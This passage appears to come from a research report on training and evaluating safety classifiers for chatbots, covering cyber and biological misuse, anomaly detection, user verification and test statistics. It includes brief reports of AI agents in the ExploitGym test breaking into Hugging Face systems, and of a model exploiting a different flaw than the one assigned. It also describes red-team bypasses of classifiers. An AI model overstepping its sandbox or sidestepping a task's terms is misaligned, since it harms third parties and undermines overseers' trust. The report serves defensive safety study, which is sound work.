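| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.972 | 46% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.993 | 43% | 96% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.993 | 68% | 96% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.900 | 0.990 | 54% | 95% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.983 | 26% | 94% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 0.982 | 29% | 88% |

On Llama 3, the two AUROCs look close, but the probe catches twice as much harmful text at the same false-positive rate. AUROC averages over every threshold, including ones that flag half of all harmless text, but a company can use only the strictest ones. Cunningham and colleagues' first-stage probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. An anomaly detector that flagged a similar share of traffic would miss between a third and three-quarters of these harmful items, which is too many even for a first stage.

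Local sparsity adds little to accuracy. On the five larger models, FreqMask-KM had an average AUROC of 0.904, compared with 0.903 for a standard set of bell curves fitted to the raw activations.

The researchers also used some harmful text to choose their detectors' settings. Chen, Kur and colleagues chose the number of clusters and features by AUROC, which they could compute only with harmful examples, and Llorente-Saguer used the harmful test prompts to choose which layer of the model to read. A builder with no harmful examples would have to guess these settings.

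### What a few harmful examples add

Chen, Kur and colleagues also tested FreqMask-KM on harmless text from two sources missing from its training data: everyday passages with a choice of endings, and ordinary requests to an assistant. With the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar harmless text, it flagged between 12% and 92% of the new harmless text, depending on the model. The AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75. On three of the six models it was below 0.5, so the detector would have done better with its scores reversed.

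They then calibrated the detector with 1% of the harmful examples and 1% of the new harmless ones. Calibration leaves the clusters alone and adjusts the scores within each:

g(x) = a_c · s(x) + b_c

Here c is the cluster containing text x, and a_c and b_c are numbers fitted for that cluster. The AUROC rose to between 0.96 and 0.99, about the same as the supervised probe's on the same test. The detector now flagged at most 4.1% of the new harmless text.

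Such a small adjustment works because the two kinds of unfamiliar text, harmful and new harmless, fall into different clusters. Half of all harmful items fell into two to nine clusters, and half of the new harmless items fell into one to three others. Calibration can raise the scores in the harmful clusters and lower them in the harmless ones. In effect, this labels some clusters as dangerous, which makes the detector a supervised classifier whose features come from benign text.

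The study used about 314,000 harmful items per model, so 1% is about 3,100. An expert could write ten harmful requests in an afternoon, and even with around ten examples of each kind, the AUROC rose to between 0.73 and 0.89.

These results may be too optimistic for two reasons. The calibration examples came from the same sources as the test items, so the detector had labelled examples from the clusters where those sources lie. A new kind of attack might fall into a cluster with no labelled examples. Chen, Kur and colleagues also added harmful and harmless examples together, so the harmless ones may account for much of the gain. A builder could try calibrating with new harmless text alone before asking anyone to write harmful text.

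### Learning from a few positives and unlabelled text

A company that has a few harmful examples usually also has a huge amount of unlabelled traffic, nearly all of it harmless. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys methods for this situation. The simplest is to treat all the unlabelled texts as benign and train a classifier to tell them from the labelled harmful ones.

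This sounds wrong, because some unlabelled texts are harmful, but it gives the right ranking. If a share π of the traffic is harmful, a text's probability in the traffic is

p_u(x) = π · p_h(x) + (1 − π) · p_b(x)

A well-trained classifier learns the ratio of p_h to p_u, which works out as

p_h(x) / p_u(x) = λ(x) / (1 − π + π · λ(x))

This score rises whenever λ rises, so it ranks texts in the same order as the ideal test. If ten requests in a million are harmful, the tempering question scores about 9,100 and the food scientist's question still scores 0.1. A few harmful examples supply the part of the ratio that an anomaly detector lacks.

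In theory, a builder doesn't even need those. *Novelty Detection with GAN* describes earlier work by Blanchard and colleagues, who compare unlabelled data with a sample known to be benign and treat anything more common in the unlabelled data as suspect. But when harmful requests are this rare, the tempering question would be only 1.1 times as common in the traffic as in the benign sample. In a billion conversations, it would appear about 110 times instead of 100, which could easily be chance.

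The number of labelled examples needed depends on how varied the harmful requests are. The simple method assumes that the labelled examples are a random sample of all harmful ones, and *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) covers how to check this. The assumption is likely to fail for a safety team, whose examples usually come from attacks it already knows. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020) addresses the harder case, in which later harmful examples differ from the labelled ones.

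Even a random sample can miss some kinds of harmful request. Suppose there are 20 equally common kinds. The chance that ten random examples miss a particular kind is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 12 of the 20 kinds would have no example. An expert could cover all 20 by writing one request of each kind. The sample would no longer be random, so the scores would be less exact, but missing a kind is probably the worse problem.

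### Whether the tests cover dual-use biology

Neither T3 nor FreqMask-KM has been properly tested on dual-use biology. T3's benchmarks cover hate speech, general attacks, and policy violations in fields such as coding, cybersecurity and human resources. Chen, Kur and colleagues tested FreqMask-KM on toxic language, harmful requests and HarmBench attacks. HarmBench includes some requests about chemical and biological weapons, but the study pools them with the other test material.

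The closest test used 46 harmful requests that attackers had reworded as students' questions, such as a request to explain a chemical reaction. T3 apparently caught 44 of them while letting 95% of the safe prompts through. But the safe prompts came from Dolly, a general collection of instructions, not from chemistry students, whose questions might have looked just as unusual as the harmful ones.

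A builder could add thousands of biologists' questions to the benign training text to stop the detector from flagging biologists. But this would also make similar harmful questions look typical, much as the toxic language in hh-rlhf's preferred answers made the rejected answers look typical. In dual-use biology, harmful and legitimate questions can be so similar that a detector that accepts one will accept the other. Labelled harmful examples or a written policy could define the boundary between them, which benign text alone can't do.

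An anomaly detector is a better fit for a chatbot with a narrow purpose. Ganguly and colleagues found that when the benign text was all mathematics, nearly every method could distinguish it from philosophy, literature or cooking. The owner of a mathematics tutoring chatbot could block anything that doesn't look like mathematics, including questions about pathogens, without anyone having to write examples of those questions.

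## How cyber content differs from biological content

Security companies have trained malware detectors on real attacks for decades. They collect malicious programs from infected computers and suspicious email attachments, then add ordinary software as harmless examples. The CVE list, a public catalogue, has recorded known software flaws since 1999. After a software maker fixes a flaw, researchers often publish an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Classifier builders can therefore collect a lot of harmful cyber text without asking a model to write any, which satisfies the second reading of "without generating hazardous examples".

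Biology offers less material from real attacks than cyber does. Biological attacks have been so rare that nobody has a comparable collection of what attackers wrote or used, and the threat-related papers used to build O'Brien and colleagues' filter report research.

The same shortage affects tests of what a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes cyber tests built from public hacking challenges and real flaws in web applications. For one biology test, OpenAI wanted procedures that weren't available online, so it asked PhD scientists to write out protocols they had used in the laboratory. They produced 52, with three questions on each.

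Collected malware provides only part of the training data a chatbot's classifier needs. It resembles harmful answers more than the requests for them, and much of it is compiled programs, while a chatbot writes source code and explanations. The most relevant examples are records of people trying to misuse a chatbot, which large AI companies have but university groups usually don't.

Another advantage of malware is that a builder can disable it. In 2020 the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs altered about ten million malicious files so that they wouldn't run, then released them for research. A detector can still learn from the rest of each file, though a skilled person could undo the change. A written laboratory protocol can't be disabled this way. The nearest equivalent is to make its details wrong, as with the deliberately incorrect recipes.

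### How quickly examples go out of date

Attackers keep changing their programs, so a detector trained on last year's malware may miss this year's. In *TESSERACT* (2019), Feargus Pendlebury and colleagues showed that some results for Android malware detectors were too optimistic because the training data included apps newer than those in the test. When they trained detectors on older apps and tested them on newer ones, performance fell substantially.

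ExploitBench is a public test in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs web-page code in Chrome, into working exploits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Astra's score as 100% but warns that the model may have seen some of these flaws in training. On one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled and used another published one. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. On these, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

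Collections of published exploits don't contain unreported flaws, but a main purpose of Astra's cyber safeguards is to stop people from finding and exploiting them. A classifier trained on these collections therefore has to recognise attempts to find flaws, whatever the flaw. This may be easier from requests than from code, because a request to search a program for weaknesses reads much the same whether or not those weaknesses are already known.

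Cyber examples also become safer to keep as they age. Once most users have installed a fix for a flaw, an exploit for it is much less useful to attackers, although some systems go without fixes for years. A vaccine can similarly reduce the danger from a pathogen, but far more slowly, and many pathogens have no vaccine. Developers can therefore reduce the harm from a leak by training on old exploits, but waiting rarely makes biological examples safer.

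The right label for the same text can also change over time. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every other model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic has proposed rating safeguard bypasses like this partly by how much they add to existing tools. An answer that only one model can write today may be routine in a year, and by that standard a classifier builder would have to relabel it.

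### Checking harm by running code

A builder can check whether an exploit works by running it on an isolated computer. ExploitGym, another public test that OpenAI used on Astra, contains 869 known flaws. For each flaw, the model must attack a machine that holds a newly generated secret. It succeeds only if it retrieves the secret by running its own code on that machine, and a second model confirms that it used the intended flaw.

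Biological results are much harder to check by computer than cyber results. OpenAI used to test whether a model could design DNA that certain proteins bind to strongly, and scored the designs with software that predicts binding. It retired the test because a higher score might only show that the model had learned to copy the software's mistakes. Someone has to do the experiment to find out whether the DNA really binds.

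Code in an answer can be run to check whether it works. This helps a blocking classifier little, because the classifier mainly has to recognise an attempt. It helps the people who grade the classifier's tests more, because they don't have to keep a checklist of correct points to compare answers with, and such a checklist is itself dangerous.

Anyone who stole an automatic checking system could use it to search for working attacks. A cook would need days to make 106 recipes to find one that worked, but a computer can try 106 programs in minutes.

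Isolation can also fail. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) refers to an incident in which agents working on the ExploitGym test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now uses a version of the test that stays offline throughout each run.

### When permission decides the label

Running an exploit shows whether it works, but not whether the person running it has done anything wrong. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to test whether a company's staff website lets people in without a password. If the company hired that person to test the site, this is ordinary security work. Without the company's permission, it is probably a crime. In the United Kingdom, for example, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer an offence. The request, the agent's commands and its final report can be identical in both cases.

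In their rules, Anthropic supports searching a system for flaws with the owner's consent, and OpenAI forbids dual-use work that lacks authorisation or goes beyond it.

More training examples can't supply this information. Let q be the share of people sending a text x who lack permission. The best possible score from the text alone is

P(harmful | x) = q

If 200 of every 1,000 people who send the website request lack permission, an ideal classifier gives all 1,000 requests a score of 0.2. Blocking the request stops 800 legitimate tests, and allowing it lets through 200 attacks. With n labelled examples of the request, the typical error in estimating q, the fraction of senders who lack permission, is √(q(1 − q)/n), which is 0.04 for 100 examples and 0.004 for 10,000. The larger dataset gives a better estimate of q, but the builder still can't use it to identify which 200 people lack permission.

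Asking users to state that they have permission doesn't solve the problem, since an attacker can make the same claim. Checking users' identities helps because it changes q. If only 5 of every 1,000 verified testers lack permission, a company might reasonably allow the request from all of them.

Permission also matters in biology, as when a licensed laboratory works on a dangerous virus. But while a website's owner can consent to a security test of the site, nobody can accept the risk of an epidemic on everyone else's behalf. For the most dangerous biological instructions, the content alone determines the label in nearly every case.

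Experts can also disagree about cyber content. OpenAI paid people to look for harmful texts that its GPT-5.3-Codex monitor had failed to block. They submitted 279 reports. OpenAI accepted a report only if two expert labellers agreed with it, and it accepted 132. Some of the other reports may have been simple mistakes, but OpenAI also lists disagreement between experts over borderline cases as a remaining risk.

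A single request may not contain enough information to judge whether it is harmful, whoever sends it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. Each step can look harmless, so a builder training a classifier to catch such an operation needs whole sequences of requests, each labelled as a unit. OpenAI calls the risk that attackers will split up their work this way "under-studied".

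### How OpenAI screens cyber requests

OpenAI sorts cyber requests to GPT-5.3-Codex into three categories similar to Anthropic's grades: low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and harmful actions. High-risk dual use includes large-scale scanning and using agents to search for security flaws.

The monitor has the same two stages as OpenAI's biology monitor, and the second looks for the upper two grades. OpenAI set the first stage to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. It tested the second on difficult texts that experts had labelled:

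| Text checked | High-risk texts caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model's answer | 88.8% | 24.1% |

The false-positive rate depends on how many of the test texts were high-risk. If, for example, 100 in every 1,000 were, the monitor caught 78 of the 100 high-risk requests and wrongly flagged about 132 of the other 900, or 15%. For answers, the false-positive rate would be 31%. These rates would be far too high for ordinary traffic, but OpenAI made the test hard on purpose, using attacks that had fooled an earlier version and borderline cases between low-risk and high-risk dual use, where even experts can disagree.

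OpenAI sends flagged requests to a weaker model and may also count the flags against the user's account. Logged-in users could do some high-risk dual-use work with GPT-5.3-Codex by default, but they had to verify their identity if they did it often.

OpenAI restricts what users outside its access programme can do with Astra, including using agents to search for flaws on a large scale and building exploits that chain several flaws together. If an account looks risky, OpenAI also switches the model to a stricter setting that refuses most dual-use cyber work. Two people can therefore send Astra the same prompt and get different answers.

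In higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read Astra's internal activations. When one is triggered, the system pauses the answer while a separate check tests whether the answer is harmful. OpenAI must retrain these classifiers for every model because activation patterns differ between models. If the training uses hazardous examples, the company has to keep them, or make new ones, for as long as it releases models.

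### How Anthropic screens cyber requests

In mid-2026, Anthropic blocked two grades of cyber use, prohibited use and high-risk dual use, on its Opus and Sonnet models as well as on Fable 5, according to its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. By October, the generally available models, including Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1, blocked most cyber work, according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

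A company can update such a classifier within weeks. Within about three weeks of launching Fable 5, Anthropic had responded to Amazon's report by training a new version that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the new version also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

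SecurityBrief Asia reports that, on average, fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions switched to the older Opus 4.8 model. This figure from Anthropic isn't an error rate either, because it includes both correct and mistaken blocks and covers subjects other than cybersecurity.

### What the companies disclose about training examples

OpenAI says more about the data it uses to train its chatbots to refuse than about the data behind its classifiers. For biology, it trained Astra's refusals on real traffic, synthetic text, and a mixture of the two based on scenarios chosen to cover many dangerous agents. For cyber, it built simulated computer environments from records of real cyber-related use, and found them much more realistic than its earlier, wholly synthetic ones. Real records seem to play a larger part in cyber, which would make sense if more of them exist.

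OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to share weaknesses. It tests the classifiers on borderline cases from real traffic, cases from its investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour it hasn't seen in use. So even with all the collected cyber material, OpenAI still generates some test examples. It doesn't explain in the system cards for GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra where the classifiers' harmful training examples came from, or whether a helpful-only model wrote any of them, so outsiders can't tell how many it generated.

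Anthropic's account of the retrained Fable 5 classifier has the same gap. The company may have used Amazon's report as a starting point and generated variations, as it did for its chemical-weapons classifiers, but it hasn't said so. It also launched a programme for security researchers to submit ways past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Their reports could supply harmful examples that no one at Anthropic had to generate.

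Privacy restricts the use of real traffic to train classifiers. Anthropic offers some business customers a system that keeps their conversations in storage the customers control and looks for suspicious patterns across requests. Help Net Security reports that nobody at Anthropic can read these conversations and that the company doesn't train classifiers on them. The system might therefore detect an attack on one of these customers' accounts without the attack becoming a training example.

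### Wider access for verified users

Because no one can confirm from a text alone that its author has permission, both companies collect evidence about the user separately. Helton, a security practitioner, describes Anthropic's process in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. Claude blocked his request and directed him to an application form. Anthropic approved him for dual-use work a few days after he applied.

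Since October 2026 Anthropic has offered three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

| Level | Work allowed | Who can apply | Usual limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

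To get Red Team access, a company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. Applicants for the Specialized level must show that they are authorised to test critical systems, and Anthropic reviews these applicants with the US government. Some things are forbidden at every level, including extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious aim. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may still block work that a user's level allows.

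Access made a large difference in OpenAI's tests of Astra. With standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for exploits that demonstrate a flaw. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for verified defenders, it completed 92%. For simulated attacks on behalf of defenders, the completion rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. On a separate test of wide-ranging cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI presents as evidence that the programme doesn't simply remove the safeguards.

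Both companies have similar programmes for biology. OpenAI's is for organisations, whereas individuals can apply for its cyber programme. This fits how permission works in each field. A biologist's employer can vouch for the laboratory and its safety rules, while a freelance security tester may need only the consent of one website's owner.

Verifying a user doesn't show that each request is legitimate. An approved tester could attack a system outside the agreed scope, or a thief could take over the tester's account. OpenAI lists both as threats.

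A company could reduce this risk by giving the classifier a list of the systems that the user may test. The company could check part of the list automatically, because website owners already prove to other online services that they control an address, often by adding a code to its settings. The classifier would compare each request's target with the list. Neither company describes doing this.

Such a list would also make training examples cheaper and safer to produce. The request to test a staff website would be harmless only if the website is on the list, so the same wording could serve as both a harmful example and its benign counterpart. A builder could make thousands of these pairs from existing requests by changing only the lists, without generating any new attacks.

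## Testing a classifier without a hazardous test set

A builder who trains a classifier without hazardous text still needs harmful items to measure its detection rate. How dangerous those items need to be depends on what is being tested. Harmful requests are enough to test an input classifier, but testing an output classifier requires harmful answers. A test of the whole system can start from requests alone, because the chatbot supplies the answers, but someone then has to judge whether each answer gave real help.

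### Grading against a model without safeguards

Anthropic graded the attacks in its paid contest against the checklists that Sharma and colleagues made from five helpful-only answers to each question. If α is the number of points on a checklist that an average helpful-only answer covers, an attack succeeded when the chatbot's answer covered at least

⌈α/2⌉ points in the contest, or max(2, ⌈α/4⌉) points in the later automated test

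where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the checklist for tempering chocolate has 12 points and an average helpful-only answer covers 8 of them. An answer that covered four would have won in the contest. In the automated test, two would be enough, provided a language model agreed that the answer addressed the original question. The automated test therefore counts some leaks that the contest would have ignored.

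The checklists for ten questions need only 50 answers from a helpful-only model. The automated test produced far more hazardous text, because Sharma and colleagues kept an attack only if a helpful-only model gave a harmful answer to it. The 10,000 attacks therefore imply about 10,000 harmful answers, or roughly 1,000 per question. Anthropic could delete these answers after grading, but the test still required generating them.

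The comparison with a helpful-only model also showed that Claude's safety training stopped only about one in eight of the contest prompts that could have worked. Without classifiers, 14% of the prompts succeeded against Claude. Even the helpful-only model gave a sufficiently detailed answer to only about 16%, probably because testers had changed the questions' meaning to get past the safeguards. Safety training therefore doesn't explain most of the 86% of prompts that failed against Claude.

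The method's main weakness is that the checklist reproduces the errors and gaps in the helpful-only model's answers. If all five answers give the same wrong temperature for chocolate, that temperature goes on the checklist, and an attacker who obtains the right one scores no point for it. If the model can provide little detail on a subject, a serious leak from another source, such as a document the user supplies, might barely raise the score.

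Anthropic didn't consider its ten questions information hazards, so it could invite 405 outsiders without giving them a list of dangerous topics. The drawback is that the test is less realistic. Sharma and colleagues themselves recommend testing with questions that malicious actors would need answered, and questions mild enough to share with hundreds of people probably fit that description less well.

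The choice of questions made a large difference. Of the 113 reports that testers submitted, only four contained a sufficiently detailed answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest. If a classifier has a blind spot covering a tenth of all dangerous questions, there is a 35% chance that ten dangerous questions picked at random will all miss it. If they do, even thousands of attacks using those ten questions won't reveal it.

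The contest found a fault in the software around the classifier that a file of labelled examples would have missed. After the output classifier correctly flagged an answer, the software could still send users up to 128 more tokens, so one report looked like a complete bypass of the system.

### How many harmful items a claim needs

A classifier that makes no mistakes in a test may still make them in use. If its true miss rate is p, the chance that it catches all of n harmful items is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

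(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln 0.05 / n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the classifier misses one item, the 3 becomes about 4.7. The rule shows how much hazardous text a builder needs to support a given claim:

| Claim about the miss rate | Harmful items needed if none are missed | If one is missed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 60 | 95 |
| Below 1% | 300 | 470 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |

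Experts could write 60 harmful requests in a few days. Writing 3,000 would take months, so a builder would be tempted to have a model generate them. A company that is satisfied with showing that its classifier misses fewer than one harmful item in 20 can therefore avoid creating most of the hazardous text.

The rule also quantifies the uncertainty in Anthropic's 2026 results. The final system had one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, which gives an upper bound of 24 per million. This bound assumes that the attempts are independent, but attackers learn from their failures.

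The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, but harmless items are safe and easy to collect. To show that the false-positive rate is below 0.05%, a builder needs to test the classifier on about 6,000 harmless items without a single false alarm. Public collections of chatbot conversations contain many more than that.

### The nuclear classifier's harmless prompts

The classifier that Anthropic built from the NNSA's warning signs raised no false alarms in its published test. The test was too small to support Anthropic's suggestion, based on this result, that the classifier wouldn't flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

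The published rates imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. Because the counts have to be whole numbers, only a few combinations fit those rates:

| Harmful prompts missed | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 210–213 | 73–83 | 286–293 |
| 12 | 229–233 | 79–90 | 312–319 |
| 13 | 248–252 | 86–98 | 338–346 |

FedScoop's total of more than 300 prompts rules out the first row. The second row is the most likely, since a reporter would probably describe 340 prompts differently. With 79 to 90 harmless prompts and no errors, the true false-positive rate could still be almost 4%. If, hypothetically, 10,000 people a day asked Claude about reactors or radiotherapy, a classifier that wrongly flagged nearly 400 of them could still plausibly pass this test.

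Even the 4% bound assumes that the prompts were independent. Since they grew out of the NNSA's examples, many may have been variations on the same idea. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of prompts made from each example, and ρ is the correlation between the classifier's errors on them. With ρ = 0.5, 80 harmless prompts made from ten examples, eight from each, would provide about as much information as 18 independent prompts. The true false-positive rate could then be as high as one in six.

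The miss rate is somewhat better established. Twelve misses among about 230 harmful prompts, or 5.2%, are consistent with a true rate of roughly 3% to 9% for similar prompts. Axios first misreported the 5.2% miss rate as harmless conversations flagged by mistake, and later corrected the story.

Anthropic could have reduced the uncertainty about false alarms without any hazardous text. If the classifier had also let through 3,000 harmless questions about nuclear power, medicine and history, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate would have been 0.1%. Anthropic later ran it on real traffic, which partly served the same purpose and turned up false alarms.

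### Disguised variants in DNA screening

By contrast, to test the software that DNA companies use to screen orders, researchers at Microsoft generated the kind of hazard that the software was supposed to catch.

Most screening tools look for similarity to known dangerous sequences. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, began to worry in late 2023 that open-source AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening tools would no longer recognise them. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested this with makers and users of the screening tools. They generated disguised variants of proteins of concern on computers and checked which ones the tools flagged.

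Some of the tools could not reliably detect the variants. Their makers released patches during the project, and the tools then caught an average of 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. *Science* published the final paper in October 2025.

That 97% depends on computer predictions of which variants would work, because the researchers didn't make any of the proteins. The predictions matter because a tool does no harm by passing a variant that doesn't work. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues tested how well redesigned proteins work by running laboratory experiments on harmless ones (*Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*). In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026), Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues later took the results as evidence that current design software may not be good enough to produce proteins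 that both keep their function and get past the patched tools.

The 2026 paper tested whether the tools could still recognise variants cut into short pieces. Two of the four tools did so robustly without changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. The test used about 5,500 sequences of concern and about 1,000 harmless ones. The harmless sequences were important because one of the weaker tools flagged too much, and testing it only on sequences of concern would have made it look better than it was.

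However, the sample somewhat favoured the tools, because Wittmann and colleagues used only variants that at least three of the four tools had already flagged when whole. The results therefore provide little information about the variants that were already hardest to detect.

The researchers treated their data as hazardous. Instead of publishing the 2026 paper's supplementary data, they require other scientists to request it through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) in Geneva. Microsoft Research describes the original project as a cybersecurity-style response with a modified form of peer review. In cybersecurity, people who find a flaw usually give the software's maker time to fix it before they publish. These controls limit who can read the data, but the variants still exist and someone has to guard them.

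### Whether anyone could have found the gap without the variants

Horvitz suspected the gap before anyone had tested for it. Anyone who knew that a tool looked for similar sequences could predict that it might miss a dissimilar one. But finding out how many variants each tool would miss, and whether a patch worked, required testing. Seeing their software fail also gave the makers more reason to rewrite it than a prediction would have.

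Harmless proteins could probably have supplied most of the missing evidence. If the maker of a screening tool added an ordinary milk protein to its list of forbidden sequences, researchers could generate disguised variants of that protein and count how many the tool missed. A tool that only measures similarity has no information about which proteins are dangerous, so it should fail on the milk protein in much the same way as on a toxin. The researchers could have used the same variants to develop the patches.

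Nobody appears to have tried this as a replacement for the original study, and it would have left some doubt because some tools use information about particular hazards as well as similarity. Their makers would still have needed a final test on real hazards, but that test could have been much smaller, and each maker could have run it on its own premises.

False alarms are easier to study. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* argues for red-teaming DNA screening, which means attacking it to find its weaknesses, but it also describes a study that used existing data. The researchers ran BLAST, a widely used program for comparing sequences, against a public protein database and found that, on average, 34% of the results wrongly indicated a similarity to a sequence of concern.

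### Government testers

A developer can leave the most dangerous tests to a government. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's work with two public bodies that test AI systems. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute both attacked several versions of Anthropic's classifiers before and after release.

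Anthropic gave the testers models with every level of protection, including none. They used helpful-only models to measure how harmful an answer was, much as Sharma and colleagues did. They also received detailed policies that listed specific forbidden requests, and could see the classifiers' scores. The scores made attacks easier because testers could tell whether each change to a prompt was helping. An ordinary attacker sees only whether the chatbot answers, so a system that withstands these testers should be even harder for outsiders to defeat.

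The testers found several kinds of weakness. One attack led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

This arrangement moves hazardous material around more than it reduces it. The government's testers have a helpful-only model and a list of forbidden requests, and Anthropic has to study their successful attacks to fix the weaknesses. The main benefit is the expertise of government specialists, who can judge answers that a company's staff can't.

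This testing also doesn't produce a detection rate. Anthropic describes the types of weakness the testers found, but not how many attempts they made or how many weaknesses might remain. The testing is voluntary, and readers have only Anthropic's account of it. The testers found some weaknesses only after release, so passing their earlier tests evidently didn't guarantee that a classifier was sound.

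### Experts who return only scores

A government agency could keep a secret set of harmful items, run the classifier on them and tell the developer only the two error rates. The NNSA already had a suitable place to do this. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the agency had been testing Claude in a top-secret environment since April 2024, which Anthropic believed was the first such use of a leading AI model.

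In the published nuclear test, by contrast, Anthropic held all the prompts, so the test couldn't include anything too secret to share with the company.

To keep the test secret, the agency would need its own copy of the classifier, because any items it sent to the developer's servers would end up in the developer's logs. The agency would then have to guard its copy as well as the test.

The developer would also learn little from an overall score alone. If a classifier misses 20 of 200 secret items, the developer can't tell whether the 20 share a theme or whether the agency labelled some of them wrongly. The agency could report a separate rate for each of five topics, but with only 40 items per topic, even a perfect score would still be consistent with a true miss rate of about 7%.

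Repeated testing makes the scores less trustworthy. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a classifier that all have a true detection rate of 90%. On a 200-item test, chance moves each score up or down by about two percentage points. If the versions' mistakes are unrelated, the best one will score about 94%, and the developer may think the classifier has improved. The agency could prevent this by limiting submissions and keeping some items for a single final test.

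Outsiders would have to trust the agency, because they couldn't check whether the items were realistic, the labels were right, or the test covered the most important hazards.

### Harmless stand-ins for a test

A stand-in task replaces the dangerous subject with a safe one that should give similar results. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a paper on measuring how much AI helps people do harm, recommends such tasks for ethical reasons but warns that they don't always predict real-world results. It proposes placing tasks on a common scale of similarity and applying results to less similar tasks only after the stand-ins have predicted results on similar tasks with an R² above 0.25 on new data.

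R² is the share of the variation in results that a prediction explains, and 0.25 is a low bar. If detection rates on hazardous subjects vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a prediction with an R² of 0.25 is still typically off by

10 · √(1 − 0.25) ≈ 8.7 points

That is only slightly better than guessing the average every time. Someone also has to run at least a few of the most dangerous tasks to find out whether the prediction holds for them.

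*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) is designed to compare a model with safeguards to the same model without them. A direct comparison would need dangerous questions with correct answers written by experts. Instead, the toolkit multiplies two numbers that are easier to get: the share of dangerous questions the model answers and, as a stand-in for the accuracy of those answers, its accuracy on a safer multiple-choice test such as WMDP.

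As an invented example, suppose a model scores 60% on the multiple-choice test and answers 90% of dangerous questions without safeguards but 5% with them. Multiplying the score by each answer rate gives 0.54 and 0.03, and the safety gap is the difference, 0.51. Nobody has to write or store correct answers to the dangerous questions, though the toolkit does use harmful requests. But the product could be wrong if the few answers that get past the safeguards are unusually good or bad, because the multiple-choice score would be the same either way.

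Developers could go further and test the whole method on a harmless subject. For example, they could write a policy against tempering chocolate, train a classifier from it, and pay people to get recipes past it. They could then publish every attack and answer for others to check. This would test the method well, including how well it handles disguised content. It would not show whether a weapons classifier built the same way would do as well, and the large differences between Anthropic's ten questions suggest that it might not.

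Deliberately incorrect answers are closer to the real subject. A blocking classifier mostly has to recognise an attempt to give dangerous help, so an answer with the wrong quantities and settings should test it nearly as well as a correct one. An expert would have to check that the errors ruin the instructions and are hard to spot and correct. The builder also wouldn't know whether the classifier treats correct answers the same way, but could check that on chocolate first.

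### Estimating misses from real traffic

Once a classifier is in use, a company can estimate its detection rate without writing any test items. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report describes using more powerful classifiers offline to look for attacks, in addition to real-time ones. The overlap in what two such classifiers flag gives a rough estimate of how much both miss.

Biologists use the same idea to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many of the next catch have marks. If the first classifier finds A harmful conversations, the second finds B, and C of these are the same, the total is approximately

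N ≈ A · B / C

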